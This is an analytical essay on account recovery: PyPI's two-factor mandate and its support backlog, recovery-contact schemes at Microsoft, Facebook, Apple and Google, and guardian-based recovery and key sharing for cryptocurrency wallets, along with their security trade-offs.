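PyPI first planned to require 2FA only for the most downloaded 1% of projects. In July 2022, it offered their maintainers 4,000 free security keys, paid for by Google's open-source security team (Fiedler, 2024, *2FA Required for PyPI*). Some people applauded the plan, and others decided to distribute their code elsewhere.

In May 2023 the administrator Donald Stufft announced that every maintainer would need 2FA by the end of the year. He argued in *Securing PyPI accounts via Two-Factor Authentication* (PyPI, 2023) that obscure projects matter too, because a single compromised project is enough to put a computer at risk. Thieves typically got in with passwords that were easy to guess or that the owner had reused on a site that later leaked them. Ee Durbin, the foundation's director of infrastructure, gave IT Brew (2023) another example, in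 which someone bought an expired domain name, used it to reset a maintainer's password and tampered with a package.

These are ordinary kinds of account theft, and Stufft did not mention AI impersonation. A cloned voice would have been of little use against a website that asked only for a password.

PyPI has required 2FA for new users since August 2023 and for all users since 1 January 2024. Users without it can still log in and browse, but they cannot upload files or manage projects.

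In *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the first year, Mike Fiedler (2024) says compulsory two-factor authentication (2FA) "drastically reduced" the risk from stolen accounts. He doesn't count takeovers before and after the change, but two incidents support his claim. PyPI (2023) reports that in late 2023 a thief took over a poorly protected account and removed its owner from four projects. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2024) describes intruders who used correct passwords to enter accounts that lacked 2FA.

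Account theft continued after two-factor authentication became compulsory. Fiedler reports that in July 2025 criminals phished four accounts and uploaded two releases of the num2words project. Fake pages can capture codes from authenticator apps, so during 2025 PyPI began asking people who use these codes on an unfamiliar device to confirm by email as well. *PyPI in 2025* (PyPI, 2025) reports that more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant second factor by the end of the year.

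### How a locked-out maintainer proves ownership

A maintainer who has lost her phone can try the following steps.

1. She logs in with her password and a recovery code. PyPI generates eight codes when she sets up 2FA.
2. If she has no codes, she opens a ticket on PyPI's public support tracker, which runs on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. PyPI's form asks for her username and the reason for the request, and has her confirm that she has no codes.
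3. Staff check the account and ask for evidence that it is hers.
4. If her project's code is on GitHub or a similar site, she can create a branch there, which is a separate line of work within the project, and give it a name that staff have chosen. It can be empty, and she can delete it afterwards.
5. If the evidence satisfies the staff, they restore her access.

The branch test comes from *Improve the handling of account recovery requests on pypi-support*, a discussion that predates the mandate, so details may have changed. It is a good test because passing requires permission to change the project's code, which a forged passport or cloned voice can't provide. However, a thief who has taken over the maintainer's GitHub account can also pass.

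The test also depends on the maintainer still having her GitHub account. According to GitHub's *Recovering your account if you lose your 2FA credentials*, support staff will not restore an account whose owner has lost both the second factor and the recovery methods. A maintainer who loses the phone that held her codes for both sites could therefore also lose her GitHub account, her best evidence to show PyPI. Someone who has never published a project has no code to offer as evidence.

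People get locked out for reasons other than a lost phone. ZanSara could still log in with a password and second factor, but had lost access to the email address on the account and could not change it. After the break-ins of 2024, PyPI marked the email addresses on all accounts without 2FA as unverified. This made it harder for thieves to use old accounts, but it could also lock out owners who had forgotten their passwords. In *Account recovery on PyPI failing due to unverified email address*, Adam describes being unable to reset a password because the address was unverified, and unable to verify the address without logging in.

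Later protections had similar side effects. PyPI now checks whether the domains in users' email addresses have expired, which blocks the trick Durbin described. Heise online's *PyPI takes action against domain hijacking and checks email addresses* reports that PyPI had withdrawn verification from over 1,800 addresses. In *Unable to log into PyPI*, a user with a working authenticator never received the new confirmation email and had to open a ticket.

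### Publishing without being able to log in

Some locked-out maintainers could still release new versions using API tokens, which are secrets that let a program upload files to PyPI without the maintainer logging in. A token may cover one project or the whole account. In *Timescales for processing PyPI account recovery requests*, sr-murthy describes losing both the authenticator app and the recovery codes but still being able to publish with tokens saved earlier.

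A token does not give access to the account itself, so its holder cannot use it to reset a password or add another maintainer. If a thief copies the token, a locked-out owner has to ask PyPI to cancel it.

A second owner protects against lockout better than a token does. PyPI's *Common questions* explains that any owner of a project can add others, so a co-owner could add a locked-out maintainer's new account. But many small projects have only one owner, who depends on the support queue if locked out.

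### The months when recovery stopped

PyPI's support was already slow years before the mandate. In January 2016, Leeming (2016) complained in *Pypi support is dead* of getting no reply for almost a month. That May, Jones (2016) wrote in *Calling for a volunteer to help admin PyPI* that he was running the site by himself and had fallen "seriously behind". In a later discussion, still before the mandate, Maarten noticed that administrators seemed to have stopped closing recovery requests after February or March. An administrator replied that recovery was still possible but there was a backlog, and that the process was deliberately manual because it was so sensitive.

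The best-documented stoppage in PyPI account recovery began in late September 2023. In *PyPI account recovery process triaging on halt*, the programmer Tarek Ziadé wrote that he broke his phone in early October and found that his backup of the recovery codes was corrupted. By January 2024 he had seen no activity on the tracker for almost four months and could not update his projects. He believed only one or two people could handle recovery requests, and offered to help for two hours every weekend.

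PyPI's developers were reluctant to accept Ziadé's offer to help restore accounts. One replied that a helper had to be honest, understand the consequences of each step and keep doing the work for a long time. Their caution was reasonable, even though Ziadé was a long-standing Python developer, because anyone who restores accounts can give a stranger control of software that thousands of people install. The same developer also argued that a temporary volunteer would clear the backlog and weaken the case for hiring someone. Ziadé objected that this made the waiting maintainers "hostages". He had a point, since they would have to wait longer because of an argument about the foundation's budget.

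Ziadé also found an avoidable delay. In one case, an administrator saw that a user had unused recovery codes and asked about them. The user did not know what they were, so the administrator had to explain. Weeks or months could pass between messages. He proposed adding a box to the form for people who had lost their codes, and the form now has one.

Later in the same discussion, an administrator who was working on the queue for about an hour each Friday reported that someone had at least looked at every request. Of these requests, 37 were for accounts that still had valid recovery codes. PyPI advertised for a support specialist in March 2024 because the work had outgrown its volunteers and "one tenth of a staff person" (*Announcing a PyPI Support Specialist*, PyPI, 2024).

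### Counting the requests

PyPI has not published monthly counts of recovery requests from before and after the mandate, but its tracker's ticket numbers give a rough idea of the load soon afterwards. GitHub numbers tickets and proposed changes in one sequence. PyPI's *Pull requests* lists Ziadé's change to the form as number 3567, opened on 26 January 2024. On 11 June, oxy-zy (2024) linked to recovery request 4150 and complained of a three-week wait. The tracker had therefore received 583 new items in about four months, or roughly 130 to 150 a month, including proposed changes and every other kind of request.

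Adam later counted 893 open tickets on the tracker, but said only that "many" were recovery requests, so 893 is not the number of people locked out. PyPI's *Labels* shows that the tracker also handles disputes over project names, network faults and support for organisations. During the discussion before the mandate, 43% of open tickets were recovery requests. The same share of 893 would be about 380, but the share could easily have changed.

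The number of open tickets is also a poor guide to waiting times. The tracker still had 536 open tickets in May 2025, according to PyPI's repository listing, although by then a paid specialist was working through the recovery requests.

### What the support specialist changed

The foundation hired Maria Ashna in July 2024. She says in her own review, *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Ashna, 2026), that recovery was four months behind before she started and that nobody had documented the support procedures. PyPI resolved 725 recovery requests between July and December 2024 and 2,221 in 2025, about 185 a month.

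By January 2026 the average wait for a first assessment was 1.5 days, excluding holidays and conferences. Getting back into an account takes longer. The specialist told sr-murthy it could take three days, a week or more, depending partly on how quickly the user replied.

An hour every Friday would have allowed 84 seconds for each of the 2,221 requests resolved in 2025, and no improvement to the form could have made up for so little time. Ashna also reports that PyPI resolved about 500 requests over project names that year and has approved more than 8,000 applications for organisation accounts.

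PyPI kept letting staff use their judgement in account recovery and paid someone to do this work, which is unusual among the institutions that have tightened their login rules. Ashna does not say how many requests staff refused or whether any impostor got through, so her figures show that the service became faster but not how accurate its decisions are.

### How far the mandate caused the backlog

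The mandate must have added some recovery requests, because users can lose a second factor only after setting one up. Stufft acknowledged in May 2023 that more people might get locked out and need an administrator's help. By August 2024, over 140,000 users had 2FA, about one in six accounts. The 185 recoveries a month in 2025 exceed the estimate for tickets of all kinds in early 2024. This suggests that demand kept rising, although some recoveries may have arrived by other routes.

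But PyPI was also growing, from over 700,000 users in June 2023 to over a million by January 2026, an increase of roughly 40%. Even with no change in the login rules, that growth would probably have brought more forgotten passwords and abandoned mailboxes. The Python Software Foundation's *Announcing Our New PyPI Support Specialist!* (2024) attributes the overload to both growth and the new security requirements, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

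The timing also doesn't show whether the mandate caused the stoppage. Account recovery stopped about three months before the general deadline, though after new users had to enrol. Malware reports had already exhausted the small team that also handled recovery. According to The Stack, two of the three people who responded to incidents were on leave in May 2023, and Durbin described being "burnt out". The staff shortage is the best-supported explanation for the stoppage, and the mandate probably made the shortage's effects worse. Measuring the mandate's share would require going through the public tickets month by month, separating lost second factors from lost mailboxes, and comparing both counts with the number of users who had 2FA.

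### Who paid for the change

Outside donors paid for much of the security work. Google's team bought the keys, and Amazon Web Services helped fund Fiedler's post as security engineer. The foundation hired a support specialist. Before that, volunteers and a few overstretched staff did the recovery work, and some of them also cleaned up after attacks.

Maintainers, many of them unpaid, had to set up an authenticator and keep their recovery codes safe. Those who were locked out lost control of their projects for weeks or months. If they had no working token or co-owner, their users had to wait for new versions. Ziadé thought the delay was tolerable unless someone found a security flaw in one of his projects, because he could not have published a fix.

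Unrelated work in the same queue delayed other users. According to another post in Ziadé's discussion, the developers of JAX, a popular numerical computing project, had to delete old releases to make room for new ones while their request for more storage went unanswered for almost three months.

Some developers complained that they were doing unpaid security work for the companies that use their software. Stufft replied that individuals benefit too, and are more vulnerable than companies, which can hire experts and buy insurance. His reply is a good argument for requiring 2FA, but it doesn't justify leaving people locked out for months. PyPI foresaw the extra lockouts in May 2023, but its first support specialist didn't start until six months after the 2FA deadline.

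## Recovery contacts and people who have nobody to name

A locked-out PyPI maintainer who has a co-owner can resume publishing without waiting for the support desk. Recovery contacts, the friends or relatives an owner names in advance, offer something similar to people with ordinary accounts. These contacts know the owner's face and voice, which a support agent doesn't, and the company doesn't have to pay them. Blessing and colleagues consider this the only kind of recovery that works reliably when someone has lost every device and password at once. But it works only for people who have someone to name.

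### Microsoft's trial

Schechter, Egelman and Reeder (2009), in *It’s Not What You Know, But Who You Know*, tested recovery contacts with users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. Each participant had named four contacts several months earlier and needed codes from any three of them.

The participant phoned or visited a contact, who went to a Microsoft website, entered the participant's email address and her own, and received a link by email. The link took her to a question about why she wanted a code, and she saw a warning if her answer suggested fraud. She then typed her name under a pledge that her answer was true, and the website gave her a six-character code to give the participant.

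The researchers invited 43 people, and 19 of them spoke to at least one contact. Seventeen of those 19 (89%) obtained all three codes. This is the paper's main result, but it leaves out people who were too busy, forgot whom they had named or never reached anyone. Of the 30 people who opened the instructions, 57% succeeded. People who had really lost their email would probably have tried harder than these participants, who were competing for gift cards.

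Eight of the 17 finished within 100 minutes, 12 within a day and 14 within two days. Remembering their contacts was a bigger problem than speed. Of the 18 people who obtained at least two codes, 13 had to look up their contacts' names, even though doing so carried a two-hour penalty in the contest.

Schechter and colleagues also tried to deceive the contacts. In one experiment, 15 people opened new email accounts in their own names and used them to ask their contacts for codes, as an impostor could have done. Of the 89 contacts whose responses the researchers classified, four (4%) sent a code or the link needed to get one, 52 (58%) alerted the account's owner, and 33 apparently ignored the message. If the owner stops the recovery at the first warning, an impostor needs three codes before any contact alerts the owner. The researchers estimated the chance of that at 0.019%, but this estimate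 is very rough because it is based on only four successes.

Telephone calls were far more effective. Nine pairs of people, nearly all of them couples or old friends, took turns calling each other's contacts to try to get a code. They succeeded in 19 of 42 calls (45%). Callers who already knew the contact succeeded in 14 of 25 calls, and the others in 5 of 17. Nobody had told the contacts about their role beforehand, so preparing them better might have lowered these rates. Even so, the owner's friends and relatives were a serious threat years before anyone could cheaply clone a voice.

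### Facebook's Trusted Contacts

Facebook introduced a similar feature in 2011 and relaunched it as Trusted Contacts in 2013. Users chose three to five friends and, if locked out, needed codes from three of them. Facebook showed a user the full list only after she correctly typed one of the names.

Gong and Wang (2014), in *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications*, pointed out that an attacker could use the same hint by guessing names from the victim's list of friends until one was right, and would then know which other accounts to steal. An attacker who controlled three of the victim's contacts could collect three codes and take the victim's account too. The victim might also be a contact for somebody else, so the attack could spread.

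In Gong and Wang's simulations on three real social networks, an attacker who started with 1,000 stolen accounts could in some cases take over hundreds of times as many. Limiting how many people could name the same friend as a recovery contact cut the expected number of victims by a factor of 10 to 100 in some cases. These scenarios are pessimistic because Gong and Wang assumed that everyone with at least ten friends used the feature and that the attacker knew everyone's contacts.

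Javed, Bletgen and colleagues (2014), in *Secure Fallback Authentication and the Trusted Friend Attack*, found a more ordinary weakness in the earlier version. Facebook ran some checks in the user's browser, where an attacker could tamper with them, instead of on its own servers. In a conference talk, Javed described testing an attack on 250 Facebook accounts and using hijacked accounts to reach more.

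By 2017 criminals were exploiting the feature's name without using the feature. The digital rights group Access Now described how they used a hijacked account to tell the owner's friends that they were "Trusted Contacts" and would soon receive a code. The criminals then requested a password reset for a friend's own account, and a friend who forwarded the code lost that account. Real contacts had to generate codes themselves, so receiving one was a sign of fraud, but few people would have known that. Most of the reports came from activists and human rights defenders in the Middle East and North Africa.

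Facebook announced in 2022 that it was withdrawing Trusted Contacts. It gave no reason, according to WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2022). In the notice quoted in Ask Leo!'s *Facebook Trusted Contacts going away*, Facebook told users to keep their email address and phone number up to date. Fraud, low use and maintenance costs are possible reasons for the withdrawal, but there is no sign that AI impersonation was a reason.

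The advice did not help people who had already lost access to both their phone number and their email address. In KOB's *Facebook password security*, a reporter describes how his mother forgot her password after changing her phone number and losing access to her old Hotmail address. She had to open a new Facebook account and lost her pictures, posts and list of friends. Trusted contacts could have prevented this if she had named enough of them while she could still log in.

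### The Apple and Google schemes

Apple and Google now offer recovery contacts, and both require the help of only one person. The table compares their rules.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
| Who qualifies | Someone over 13 (the age varies by country) with iMessage and a reasonably recent Apple device | Anyone with a Google Account, except a child account; each person can help up to 25 others |
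| Acceptance | Automatic for members of the owner's Family Sharing group; others must accept an invitation | Everyone must accept an invitation within 7 days |
| Wait before first use | None stated | A further 7 days |
| What the contact sees | A six-digit code to pass on, or a prompt to hold the two phones together | Three numbers, one of which matches the number on the owner's screen |
| Time to respond | None stated | 15 minutes, after which the owner can request a new number |

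Apple's scheme can also restore end-to-end encrypted data. Apple's *Account recovery contact security* describes how it divides the necessary secrets.

1. When the owner names a contact, her device creates a recovery key that protects her iCloud data. It then encrypts the recovery key with a second, random key.
2. The device sends the encrypted recovery key to the contact and the random key to Apple. Neither can unlock anything alone. The contact's device also stores a separate secret, created by Apple, which can authorise a password reset.
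3. If the owner is locked out, she confirms some account details and then phones or visits the contact, who reads her a six-digit code from the settings on an Apple device.
4. She enters the code, and the two devices open an encrypted connection. The contact's device sends her the encrypted recovery key and the secret.
5. Her device presents the secret to Apple, which sends back the random key and allows her to reset the password. The device can then decrypt the recovery key and open her data.

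If someone is actively using the account, Apple also asks for a recent device passcode or an iCloud security code, which makes it harder for a recovery contact to take the account from its owner.

Apple does not know whom the owner has named until a contact starts helping her. This protects the contacts' privacy, but Apple cannot remind her who they are, so it tells users to remember for themselves. Most people in Microsoft's trial could not remember whom they had named after a few months.

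*Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo* (Mishra, Colombo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that gives everyone in the owner's address book either a real piece of the recovery key or a worthless imitation, so a criminal cannot tell whom to target. The owner's new phone collects the pieces as she gets back in touch with people, which means she doesn't have to remember whom she chose. The system is still a prototype, and it would help people with short address books least.

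An Apple user with no recovery contact may still get in with a trusted phone number or another device. If she has neither, she has to wait, and Apple's *If you forgot your password and can't sign in* warns that this can take several days or more. A parent asked about the wait in a support forum thread, *How long is the wait period for Apple account password reset issue?* (Afghann, 2025), and a reply quoted Apple's statement that contacting its support staff cannot shorten it.

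Google's instructions, *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*, do not mention a key on the contact's device. An owner who can't log in chooses her contact from the available checks and gets a number, which she gives to the contact. The contact picks that number from three options. Someone who guesses is right a third of the time, so the choice mainly guards against a careless tap. If Google still has doubts, it places a temporary hold on the account and notifies the owner, who can reject the request if it isn't hers.

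A new Google recovery contact may take up to two weeks to become usable, and users cannot add one while locked out. Google also excludes members of its Advanced Protection Program from using recovery contacts, so a reporter in the program who has lost all her security keys cannot ask a friend to help her regain access.

Google's launch announcement, *Recovery Contacts*, presents the feature as help for people who have lost a phone or have an outdated recovery number, and does not mention AI impersonation. Neither company's pages on the feature report how many people have named a contact, how often recovery succeeds or how often impostors get through, so Microsoft's small trial, now 17 years old, is still a better guide to what users can expect.

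### Recovery by colleagues

An employer can find contacts for its staff more easily than Apple or Google can for the public. When Schechter and colleagues wrote their paper, Microsoft had long allowed a manager or co-worker to request a temporary password for a locked-out employee.

Bicakci, Sekmen and Uzunay (2025), in *Balancing Security and Usability in Enterprise FIDO Passkey Recovery With Peer Assistance*, apply the idea to passkeys. Their method splits a key so that an employee can recover her passkeys with a colleague's help, without the company relying on Apple's or Google's cloud to keep copies. They argue that the method would also withstand a later break-in at the company's own server.

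*Formal Verification of Peer-Assisted FIDO2 Passkey Recovery Protocol with Tamarin* (2026) found otherwise in a closer check, which used software to search a mathematical model of the protocol for possible attacks. The original design had four flaws, three of which could expose keys. One allowed an attacker to move from employee to employee through the people each had chosen to trust, much as in Gong and Wang's simulations. The paper's repaired version passed the same analysis. Both papers study the design, so neither establishes whether colleagues would recognise an impostor on the phone.

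### When the caller sounds like a friend

With recovery contacts, the impostor targets a friend or relative instead of the company. That person may take a familiar voice as proof, as a manager who approves a reset at work may. A daughter who hears what sounds like her mother in distress, calling from a borrowed phone, may feel no need to check further. The borrowed phone is also believable, because people who need this help have often lost their own.

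Apple's *Get a recovery code for a friend or family member* tells contacts to give the code only to the account owner. An honest contact following that rule would have refused many of the callers in Microsoft's trial, who were asking for someone else's code. The rule would not protect against a good imitation of the owner. A cloned voice could plausibly give a stranger the advantage that only friends and relatives had in 2009, but no trial seems to have measured how large that advantage would be.

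Requiring only one contact makes the impostor's job easier. If each contact independently gave in to 45% of calls, an impostor would get codes from at least three of four contacts about 24% of the time, but would fool a single chosen contact 45% of the time. A stranger's real chance should be much lower, because the impostor would still need to know whom the owner had named and pass Apple's or Google's other checks. A former partner or a relative may already have most of that information.

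Meeting in person is the best defence against a cloned voice. Apple's newer option works well for this because the contact holds one phone over the other and nobody has to read out a code. But it doesn't help if the account owner is stranded abroad, or if the person beside her is forcing her to ask for help.

An agreed phrase lets a recovery contact verify the account owner from a distance. The two choose a few unrelated words face to face, and the contact refuses to help a caller who cannot give them. They should not put the phrase in an email or text message, where someone who has broken into either person's account could find it. A criminal might also call the owner first, in the contact's cloned voice, and ask her to repeat the phrase, so only the person asking for help should say it.

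People will forget the phrases they agree on with their contacts, just as they forget answers to security questions. Unlike a website, a contact can then ask about last week's lunch or call someone who is with the owner. But if she accepts an excuse for a forgotten phrase, a persuasive impostor can use the same excuse. A video call is a weaker alternative because AI can fake faces too.

Companies can reduce the harm when a contact makes a mistake. Microsoft's prototype emailed the other contacts after one of them obtained a code, so they could call the owner. Google's hold gives the owner time to object, if she can still receive the warning.

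### How many people have nobody

A 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 8% of American adults, more than 20 million people, had no close friends. Many of them could name a sister or an adult son as a recovery contact. If three-quarters have a suitable relative, about 2% of adults, or 5 million people, have nobody to name. The three-quarters is a guess, so the estimate is only a rough indication of scale.

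The true number could easily be higher. A close friend may have an Android phone, which rules her out as an Apple contact, or the account owner may not trust her with access to their email. Household surveys also leave out prisoners. Mishra and colleagues point out that a scheme that requires a fixed group of five contacts forces someone with three trustworthy friends to include people she trusts less. Apple and Google avoid this by accepting one contact, which helps isolated people, but an impostor then has to fool only one person.

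People leaving an abusive partner may have that partner as their recovery contact. If a victim chooses a partner who is in her Family Sharing group, Apple adds him without asking him to accept. Apple's extra passcode check gives her little protection if he has watched her unlock her phone. Removing him as a recovery contact stops him from using that role to get into her account, but it may alert him, as deleting an abuser's passkey may.

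A contact outside the home can be very valuable to a woman living with an abuser. Apple's personal safety guide recommends naming one so that users can get back into their accounts if someone changes their password without permission. But the abuser may have cut her off from her friends, and any she still has may also be his friends. At Google, she would have to wait at least a week before a new contact could help her.

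A recent migrant may have a large, loyal family living entirely in another country. Her sister cannot meet her in person, may be asleep when she calls, and has 15 minutes to respond if they use Google. The migrant can request another number in the morning, so the time difference usually delays recovery rather than locking her out permanently. Apple's rules are a harder barrier if nobody in her home country can afford an iPhone. A new friend nearby might be easier to reach, but the migrant may not yet know her well enough to trust her.

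Someone in prison usually cannot open a recovery page and phone a contact at the same time. By the time she is released, her old phone number may belong to somebody else, and her contacts may have moved or lost touch. Her account is also more exposed while she is away, because Apple's extra passcode check applies only to accounts in active use, so a dishonest contact has one less obstacle. Schechter and colleagues suggested requiring fewer codes for dormant accounts, which would help both returning prisoners and dishonest contacts.

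An older woman who named her husband as her recovery contact years ago may not think to update the setting after he dies. Apple cannot warn her, because it does not know whom she named. In the Pew survey, people over 65 were more likely than younger adults to have at least five close friends, so old age by itself is a poor guide to who lacks a contact. But friends of the same age may die or become too ill to help within a few years of each other. Naming someone younger and checking the list every year both reduce this risk.

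### Libraries, charities and lawyers as contacts

An organisation could act as the contact for people who have nobody else. Google lets people with work accounts help others recover their accounts, so a charity worker could do this today. Apple would require her to have an Apple device and iMessage. Both companies describe the role as one for family and close friends, and their schemes fit organisations badly. An employee who leaves may take the role with her, and a closed library cannot respond within 15 minutes.

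The organisation would also have to recognise its clients. A librarian who has met someone twice is in much the same position as a support agent. She could require clients to come in person and compare them with photographs taken when they signed up. That would keep out remote impostors, but the library would have to store the photographs safely and train its staff.

Even a small scheme would cost money. Suppose a charity signs up 500 people, spends half an hour on each, and pays its staff £20 an hour. Enrolment costs £5,000. If 5% of the clients need help in a year and each case takes an hour, recovery adds only £500. Under Google's limit of 25 people per contact, the charity would need at least 20 accounts. The charity's donors would pay for the scheme, which would save the platform some support work.

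Those accounts are also a security risk, because a criminal who took over one could try to enter 25 others, all belonging to people with few friends who might notice. Gong and Wang's defence was to limit how many people relied on the same contact, whereas many people would rely on an institutional contact. Requiring two members of staff to approve each recovery would reduce the risk, but neither Apple nor Google offers that option.

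A lawyer has professional duties and is likely to keep better records, but charges a fee. At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, a half-hour recovery would cost $150. That may be reasonable for someone whose account holds business records, but many people who have just lost their papers or left prison could not afford it.

Some charities already help with lockouts without acting as named contacts. Access Now runs a free helpline for activists, journalists and human rights defenders. It is open every day and promises a reply within two hours. Its staff can advise on a hijacked account, but the platform decides whether to return it.

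For most isolated people, a sealed envelope would probably be more practical than an institutional contact. The account owner prints a backup code and leaves it with a library, charity or lawyer. The holder doesn't need a particular phone or have to respond within minutes. The code should work only with the owner's password, so that a dishonest employee can't use it to log in. Staff still have to check that the person asking for the envelope is the owner, who may have lost her identity card along with her phone.

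## Cryptocurrency wallets recovered by guardians

Many cryptocurrency owners keep a similar envelope containing a seed phrase, a list of words that can rebuild the wallet's secret key on a new phone. The phrase usually works without a password, so anyone who opens the envelope can take the money. An owner who loses both her phone and the phrase has no support desk to contact. Some newer wallets therefore let her name guardians, which are people, devices or services that can approve a new key.

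### When nobody can make an exception

A bitcoin payment needs a signature from the private key that controls the coins. The computers that run the network check the signature but not the payer's identity. River's *What happens to lost bitcoin?* explains that coins whose key is lost stay on the public ledger, but nobody can spend them. Proving his identity would not help James Howells recover the bitcoin on a hard drive he accidentally threw out. That bitcoin was worth nearly $300 million when River, which sells and stores bitcoin, wrote about it.

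Bitcoin has had no support desk since it began in 2009, because its purpose was to let people hold money without a bank, not because of AI impersonation.

Nobody knows how many bitcoins are lost, because coins whose keys are lost look the same on the ledger as coins left idle. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in 2017 that 2.78 to 3.79 million were lost, or 17% to 23% of those in existence. *Nearly 4 Million Bitcoins Lost Forever, New Study Says* (Roberts and Rapp, 2017) reports that the company sorted coins by age and activity, then sampled some groups to estimate the share lost. A split in the currency that summer gave owners of idle wallets a reason to use them, which helped show who still had their keys. Chainalysis kept the full method confidential. Both the low and high estimates include about a million coins belonging to Bitcoin's vanished inventor, Satoshi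 Nakamoto.

According to *Old Bitcoin wallets keep waking up* (Roberts, 2024), a later, simpler Chainalysis count found that about 1.8 million bitcoins, excluding Nakamoto's, had not moved for at least a decade. But 172 of these old wallets came back into use in one typical week, so the count includes some coins that their owners were just holding. It also misses any lost coins that moved more recently.

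River estimates that 1.57 million bitcoins have been lost. CryptoSlate reports that River assigned wallets a probability of loss based on how long they had been idle, and excluded Nakamoto's. However, the summary on River's page puts the loss at nearly 4 million, and its newsletter, *How Much Bitcoin Is Gone Forever?*, puts it at 3 to 4 million. River also recommends its own storage service to avoid such losses. Loss is nearly certain only for coins sent to addresses that have no usable key. *Bitcoin Burn Addresses* (2025) found 3,197.61 bitcoins in 7,905 such addresses, or 0.016% of the supply.

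Excluding Nakamoto's coins, perhaps the best guess is that about 1.5 million bitcoins, or 8% of the supply, are lost. Roberts suggests that the number of idle coins will eventually settle near that figure, and River's estimate is only a little lower, but both treat idleness as a sign of loss. Neither estimate shows how many people lost money, because one person may own many wallets. Many of the coins were also nearly worthless when their owners lost the keys, so the total is a poor guide to how often careful owners lose access today.

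The locked-out owner bears the whole loss, and other holders gain slightly because their coins become scarcer. Nakamoto called lost coins "a donation to everyone" in a 2010 remark that River quotes.

### How guardians approve a new key

Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, can hold money in a smart contract, a program that the network runs. The program can include a rule for replacing the owner's key. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, promoted this method in a 2021 essay. His later post *Ethereum Social Custody* describes a wallet in which one key signs everyday payments and a set number of guardians can replace that key if the owner loses it.

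Argent, a wallet launched in 2018, works as follows.

1. The owner names her guardians. Argent's *How to add a guardian* says that every wallet starts with an automated guardian, run by the company, which checks her email and phone. She can add a friend's wallet, a second device of her own or a hardware wallet, which is a small device that stores keys. A new guardian becomes active after 36 hours, and she pays a network fee.
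2. If she loses her phone, any one guardian can lock the wallet to stop a thief from spending.
3. She installs the app on a new phone, enters her username and contacts her guardians, according to Argent's *Seed phrases*.
4. At least half the guardians approve the new key.
5. A waiting period of 36 hours begins, during which she can try to cancel the request if it is not hers.
6. If nobody cancels, the new key takes control and the old one stops working.

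Argent's guardians cannot spend the owner's money directly, but enough of them acting together could approve a key of their own and then spend everything, even though Argent tells users that guardians can never access their funds. The main defence against this is the waiting period. Argent alerts the owner by email, text message and push notification, but under its rules she may need help to cancel the recovery.

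| Guardians | Approvals needed to recover | Signatures needed to cancel, counting the owner's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

An owner with one guardian can cancel a recovery alone. If she has five, three dishonest guardians can start a recovery, and she then has 36 hours to get both of the others to help her cancel it. Whatever the number of guardians, if just enough of them conspire to start a recovery, she needs all the rest to cancel it. Requiring guardians' help is meant to stop a thief who has her old phone from cancelling every recovery she starts.

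Candide's *Account Recovery* describes another guardian system, in which the owner can cancel a recovery alone. This protects her better against disloyal guardians but less well against a thief who has her key, since the thief can also cancel the recovery.

Waiting periods range from Argent's 36 hours to a default of 14 days at Candide, according to Ethereum IPTF, which publishes design guides for institutions. A two-week wait gives an owner on holiday time to notice an attack, though an owner in hospital may still miss it. It also leaves an owner who really has lost her phone without her money for that time. In a review of a later Argent wallet with a one-week period, Consensys Diligence's *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (2023) warns that owners have to monitor their wallets and act swiftly.

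### Splitting a key into shares

Guardian recovery differs from secret sharing, which divides the key itself. The standard method of secret sharing, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, hides the key *k* in a curve. If recovery needs three of five shares, the curve is *y* = *k* + *ax* + *bx*², where *a* and *b* are random and the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the whole curve, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. Two points are consistent with every possible key, so two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about it.

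With secret sharing, three holders who pool their shares have the original key and can spend the money at once, without a waiting period or a public warning. If the owner falls out with a holder, her safest remedy is to move the money to a new key, because she cannot make him forget his share. With a guardian wallet, she could instead remove the guardian. However, secret sharing works for a bitcoin key or any other secret, costs no network fee and keeps the holders' names off the public ledger.

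Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *Cryptographic Key Recovery for Cryptoasset Custody and Financial Technologies*, surveyed 77 recovery systems from the research literature. They found that 38 restore the old secret, 16 transfer control to something new, as guardian recovery does, and 16 combine the two. The other seven are forensic tools or frameworks. They argue that the design of a system that restores an old key should specify whether the owner must then replace it, since whoever found the lost phone may have a copy, but many of the designs leave this out.

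### Three approvals out of five

Suppose an owner has five guardians and needs three approvals. If each guardian is reachable with probability *p*, independently of the others, recovery succeeds with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five guardians are reachable. At *p* = 0.8 they are 0.2048, 0.4096 and 0.3277, which add up to a 94.2% chance of recovery. At *p* = 0.5, which might describe guardians she has not spoken to for years, the chance falls to 50%.

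The same formula gives the risk of theft if *p* is the chance that a guardian is dishonest or falls for an impostor. The last column of this table sets that chance at 10%.

| Approvals needed out of 5 | Recovery succeeds if each is reachable 80% of the time | Recovery succeeds if each is reachable 50% of the time | Enough guardians approve a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 81.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
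| 4 | 73.7% | 18.8% | 0.05% |

Lowering the threshold from three approvals to two nearly eliminates failed recoveries when guardians are reachable, but makes theft more than nine times as likely. Adding guardians without raising the threshold has a similar effect because an impostor has more people to try. If an impostor fooled each guardian as often as callers fooled contacts in Microsoft's trial, adding a fifth guardian would raise the impostor's chance of getting three approvals from 24% to 41%.

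These figures assume that guardians succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that three of the five live together, share a router and a safe, and go on holiday together, so that they are all reachable or all unreachable. Each is still reachable 80% of the time, but recovery now succeeds only 80% of the time, because the other two guardians cannot meet the threshold without them. If there is a 10% chance that one criminal gains control of all the devices in the house, the risk of theft rises from 0.9% to 10%. A flood could also make guardians spread across one town unreachable at the same time.

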